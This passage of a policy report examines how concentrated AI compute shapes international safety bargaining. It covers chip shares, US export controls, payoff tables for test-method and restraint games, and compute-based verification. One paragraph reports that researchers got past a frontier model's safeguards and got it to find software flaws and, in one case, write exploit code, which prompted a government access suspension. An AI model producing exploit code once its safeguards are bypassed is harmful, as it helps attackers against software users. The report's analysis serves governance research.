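These figures measure peak computing speed, but how well chips run AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast the chips exchange data. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's work, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50% of peak capacity in mid-2026 but about 73% of estimated capacity for running agents. On the second measure, the index for chip designers would be at least 0.53. The capacity estimate is theoretical, though, and in a test with one model, Nvidia's newest system reached only about half the predicted output.

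### What could spread compute more widely

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. It has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, and Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. This shift makes China less dependent on American chip designers but does not necessarily raise its share of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's expected revenue growth is 60%, so its chips would have to offer much more computing power per dollar each year to keep its share steady.

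Other countries are building their own data centres. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of large projects outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it expects Europe to have by 2031. It assumes that China will own about 15% of the world's AI compute that year, Europe 5% and all other countries except the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with about 69%. The index would then be roughly 0.5, slightly below today's. Some of the projects may never be finished, and a national data centre can still depend on foreign companies. Stanford HAI reviewed "sovereign AI" products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they give governments more control over infrastructure and data but often leave them dependent on foreign suppliers in different ways.

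Nvidia faces a more immediate challenge from its own customers. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and shipments of these chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Amazon also designs its own chips. If Nvidia's share of computing power fell to 50% and Google's rose to 30%, the index for chip designers would drop from at least 0.40 to about 0.35. The index for the designers' home countries would not change, because Google is also American. Both companies would still need TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

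## How concentrated compute changes the bargaining

A few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so a safety norm needs fewer parties to be effective. This concentration also gives the strongest parties more say over the norm's terms, and it could make it easier for outsiders to check whether large developers keep their promises.

### How few parties a norm needs

Belfield argues that if governments wanted every very large training run to pass a safety review before it started, they could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since almost nobody else can afford such runs. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

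The United States and China have received more than four-fifths of recent AI computing power, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier training. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would also matter, because their companies could otherwise supply a developer that refused to take part. An agreement among these five governments would not require a UN forum with nearly 170 states.

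The other states still face the risks, but most have no leverage. Peru's government, for example, has little that a frontier lab needs. Its delegates can ask at a broad forum for protection, but the large powers can ignore them.

The argument for a small group is weaker if developers just behind the frontier can soon match the leaders. In June 2026 Anthropic checked whether other models could find the software flaws that its new Fable 5 had found in one outside test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found them too. An agreement among US labs alone would therefore not have kept that ability out of reach. The flaws were fairly minor, so this doesn't show that Kimi could match the American models' most dangerous capabilities. But it suggests that a small group would have to admit new members as more developers caught up.

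### The test-method game with an outside option

An outside option is what a party gets if talks produce no agreement. In the test-method game, the blocs preferred different methods, A and B, and neither gained anything unless both chose the same one. Now suppose Bloc 1 has most of the compute. It can test nearly all the leading models at home, and foreign customers will buy them even without a common method, so its outside option is now 2.5, while Bloc 2's is still 0.

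| | Bloc 2 uses A | Bloc 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 2.5, 0 |
| **Bloc 1 uses B** | 2.5, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Bloc 2 uses A, Bloc 1 gets 3 from using A and 2.5 from using B. If Bloc 2 uses B, Bloc 1 gets 2.5 from A and 2 from B. Bloc 1 therefore does best with A whatever Bloc 2 does. Bloc 2 can work this out, and it accepts A because it then gets 2 instead of 0.

Bloc 2 can no longer get its own method, but it now gets a payoff of 2 for certain. When the blocs had to guess, each could expect only 1.2 on average.

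The result is the same for any Bloc 1 outside option between 2 and 3. Below 2, Bloc 1 would rather accept B than have no common method, so the two sides again disagree over which method to use. Above 3, Bloc 1 does better alone than under an agreement on its favourite method, so it has no reason to agree.

Bloc 2 could still get an agreement by compensating Bloc 1. If Bloc 1's outside option is worth 3.5, it loses 0.5 by agreeing on A, while Bloc 2 gains 2. Bloc 2 could offer minerals or access to its customers worth 1 to Bloc 1. If this also reduced Bloc 2's payoff by 1, Bloc 1 would end up with 4 and Bloc 2 with 1, and both would be better off than without a deal.

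A strong outside option also makes promises of restraint harder to sustain, because a bloc that has one has less to lose if the agreement fails. In the restraint game, each bloc got 1 a round once restraint had collapsed, and δ^k had to be at least 1/3. If the compute-rich bloc would get 2 in an open race, its threshold rises to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. When a breach takes three rounds to notice, that bloc must value the future more, with a δ of at least 0.79 rather than 0.69.

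The example treats each bloc as a single decision-maker, although the US government and its labs often want different things. It also ignores the possibility that B is the better test, and it leaves out fairness. People in bargaining experiments often reject offers they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them with nothing, and a government that had to defend a foreign standard at home might do the same.

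Bloc 1's outside option of 2.5 isn't fixed either. If foreign AI agents kept breaking into Bloc 1's power companies, going without a common method would be worth much less to it. Bloc 1's advantage may also shrink with time. If Bloc 2 expects to make its own chips in a few years, it might stall until Bloc 1's outside option falls below 2, and Bloc 1 would do better to settle early.

### US chip controls on China

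The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The US has both tightened and loosened its policy on direct sales. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. That December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The H200 was still the best chip that Chinese companies could buy in November 2026, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were ordering few, The Straits Times reported.

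Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips abroad. An October 2023 rule barred chip exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the rule did not clearly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

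On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule intended to stop the renting of GPUs. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two linked sites. Operators already above the limit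 have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit is low. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. According to another law firm's analysis, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

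Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, unless the recipient belongs to a US company. BIS considers these countries likely routes for smuggling.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale adds that BIS backed a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says that some of these rental arrangements have been illegal since 2023.

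### Whether the controls help or hurt the talks

US export controls on chips could give Washington leverage over China, because China wants chips that US officials can grant or refuse. The best evidence that access to chips can win concessions comes from the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems while it was seeking US technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

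The US government has not publicly made China an offer like this on AI safety. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. If the controls stay in place whatever China does about testing or incident reports, they give China no reason to do more.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose rules for frontier AI had passed an international agency's checks could import advanced chips. This would give China a way to end a restriction that is otherwise permanent. It would also oblige the United States to let China buy the best chips if China complied, which current US policy tries to prevent.

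The US and China have bargained over chips before. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 chip sales to a deal on Chinese rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets. China had used its controls on rare earths to regain access to the chips, and safety played no visible part in the exchange.

Critics argue that the controls destroy the trust that safety talks need. China's commerce ministry complained that the November rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The controls also create a practical problem, because a Chinese official who expects US inspectors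 to look for chips to ban has a good reason to keep the inspectors out of data centres, even if their official task is to check safety promises.

Before the summit, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the planned talks on AI safety. The leaders still met, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm. Five days later, China extended the pause on its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Companies use these materials in chips and weapons.

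China may be postponing its retaliation. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the option to escalate if the next US restriction goes further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and noted that US agencies had different practices. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the US government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Such a split would make any offer to relax the controls less credible, since China couldn't be sure that every agency would honour it.

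The controls also encourage China to build its own supply of chips, which would eventually end US leverage. The small number of H200 orders fits this, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, well before the controls. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, and independent forecasters also expect them to trail Nvidia until at least 2030. The United States therefore probably has several years in which it could trade access to chips for concessions on safety.

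### Cutting off access to a model

A government can also restrict the finished model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

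The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered the problem minor and disagreed with the order, but complied.

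The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised US agencies expanded early access to powerful new models, rapid warnings about serious ways around the models' safeguards, and compute for government research. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

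This is good evidence that the US government can use access to get concessions from a lab. It is harder to tell how much the government gained, because some of the promises continued work Anthropic was already doing. There is no sign that the government used the suspension to ask foreign governments for anything.

Foreign governments could still draw a lesson from it, because their companies and agencies lost a tool within hours through a decision they had no part in, and allies were treated no better than rivals. Washington reinforced that lesson when it briefly told labs that autumn not to share new models with British testers. A threat to cut off access may win concessions from a country that depends on US models, but each threat gives that country another reason to find an alternative, such as Chinese models with published weights.

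### Using compute to check promises

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, is an early account of how governments could use compute to govern AI. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and deny them to particular users, and few companies make the chips.

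Belfield would begin by requiring companies to notify the government before training runs above a compute threshold and to assess the risks. Data centres would later send auditors anonymised reports on their chip use. In one scheme he describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without seeing what it is computing.

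Random checks can work well for detecting a large training run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared project. If an inspector can tell what each chip is doing and checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is 95%, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If the data centre secretly used that many of its chips, eight random checks would give the same chance.

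The inspector can only pick from chips on the register. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about 20 times the computing power needed for that run. Those chips may be scattered among many owners, but if the register left them out, inspectors would miss much of what they most wanted to find.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to check rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The methods overlap deliberately, so that if a state defeats one, another may still detect the violation. The researchers also warned that some of the technology had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

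| Tool | What it could show | State of readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Which models need closer attention | In use in EU and Californian law |
| Customer checks | Who uses a data centre's chips | Required under the November US rule |
| Chip registry | Where each chip is and who owns it | No international registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared use matches actual use | No international inspectors |
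| Features built into chips | A chip's location, or what it computed | Nvidia has optional location software; proof of what a chip computed needs more research |

The tools in use depend on companies' own records and one government's authority over them. The tools that are still missing would require rivals to let outsiders into some of their most secret buildings. Belfield points out that the comparable system for nuclear energy took decades to build.

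If verification tools worked, they could offset some of the effect of a strong outside option. A compute-rich bloc that gets a payoff of 2 when restraint collapses needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.79 to keep complying if a breach takes three rounds to detect, but only 0.5 if inspectors detect it after one.

### What makes compute matter less

Belfield's argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous, visible data centres. He accepts that the argument would be weaker if developers could spread training across many small sites.

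Algorithms have also been improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The estimate was uncertain, and its full range implies about one and a half to four years. Either way, a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering models with the abilities it was meant to cover.

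Training DeepSeek's V3, the basis for the model that alarmed governments in January 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported that the main training process, excluding earlier experiments, took 2.8 million chip-hours. The 750 chips that the November rule allows could do that in about five months.

Copying another model's answers lets a developer skip some, but not all, of its own training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors. Chip controls don't stop this method, because the original lab has already paid for the compute.

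Models with published weights have a similar effect, because users can run a model with far less compute than its developer needed to train it. If the Singapore group is right that such models are at most a year behind the best closed ones, a lead in compute gives governments limited time to prepare for a dangerous ability. An agreement that takes two years to negotiate would then come too late for the models it was meant to cover.

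Developers have also moved more of their computing to later stages. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error, as on the initial training. The EU's threshold counts compute used in that stage. A threshold can't easily count compute used after release, when a user may run the model for longer on a task or have it try the task many times, as in the hacking puzzles example.

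This last change weakens training thresholds much more than it weakens compute as a source of power. Someone who wants to run thousands of agents for weeks still needs many chips, and will probably rent them from a large cloud company. That gives the company, and the government that regulates it, another chance to notice what the customer is doing.

### What states with little compute do

Some states pool their resources. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One site could train a model well above the EU's threshold, or let European officials test large models without renting an American data centre. The chips would probably still come from Nvidia, so pooling would reduce but not end Europe's dependence on American companies.

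Some countries with less compute can bargain with something else that the compute-rich countries need. The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, which helped the Emirates obtain US chips. The EU has its large market. China has substantial compute, though much less than the United States, and has used its minerals as leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, a degree of control that few countries have over any material. Its export controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war.

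Countries that host data centres have a weaker position. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures may help Malaysia persuade Washington that it is preventing smuggling, and they could later support a chip registry. But US officials have said they may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, so Malaysia is partly responding to pressure. The November rule also makes it easier to supply an American-owned data centre in Malaysia than a Malaysian-owned one, so Malaysia could end up hosting data centres with less control over how companies use the chips.

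Governments can also join a supply-chain coalition such as Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI requires. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore were among the first members, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. At a summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, Trump also promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on any single supplier of critical minerals.

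Membership in a coalition such as Pax Silica may bring investment and a chance to be heard in Washington, but it offers limited protection. Singapore was an early member, and in November the United States still put it on the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. These coalitions focus mainly on securing supply. A government that provides energy, minerals or land could ask for early warning of AI incidents or a role in testing, but the announced deals have mostly covered chips, investment and keeping technology away from China.
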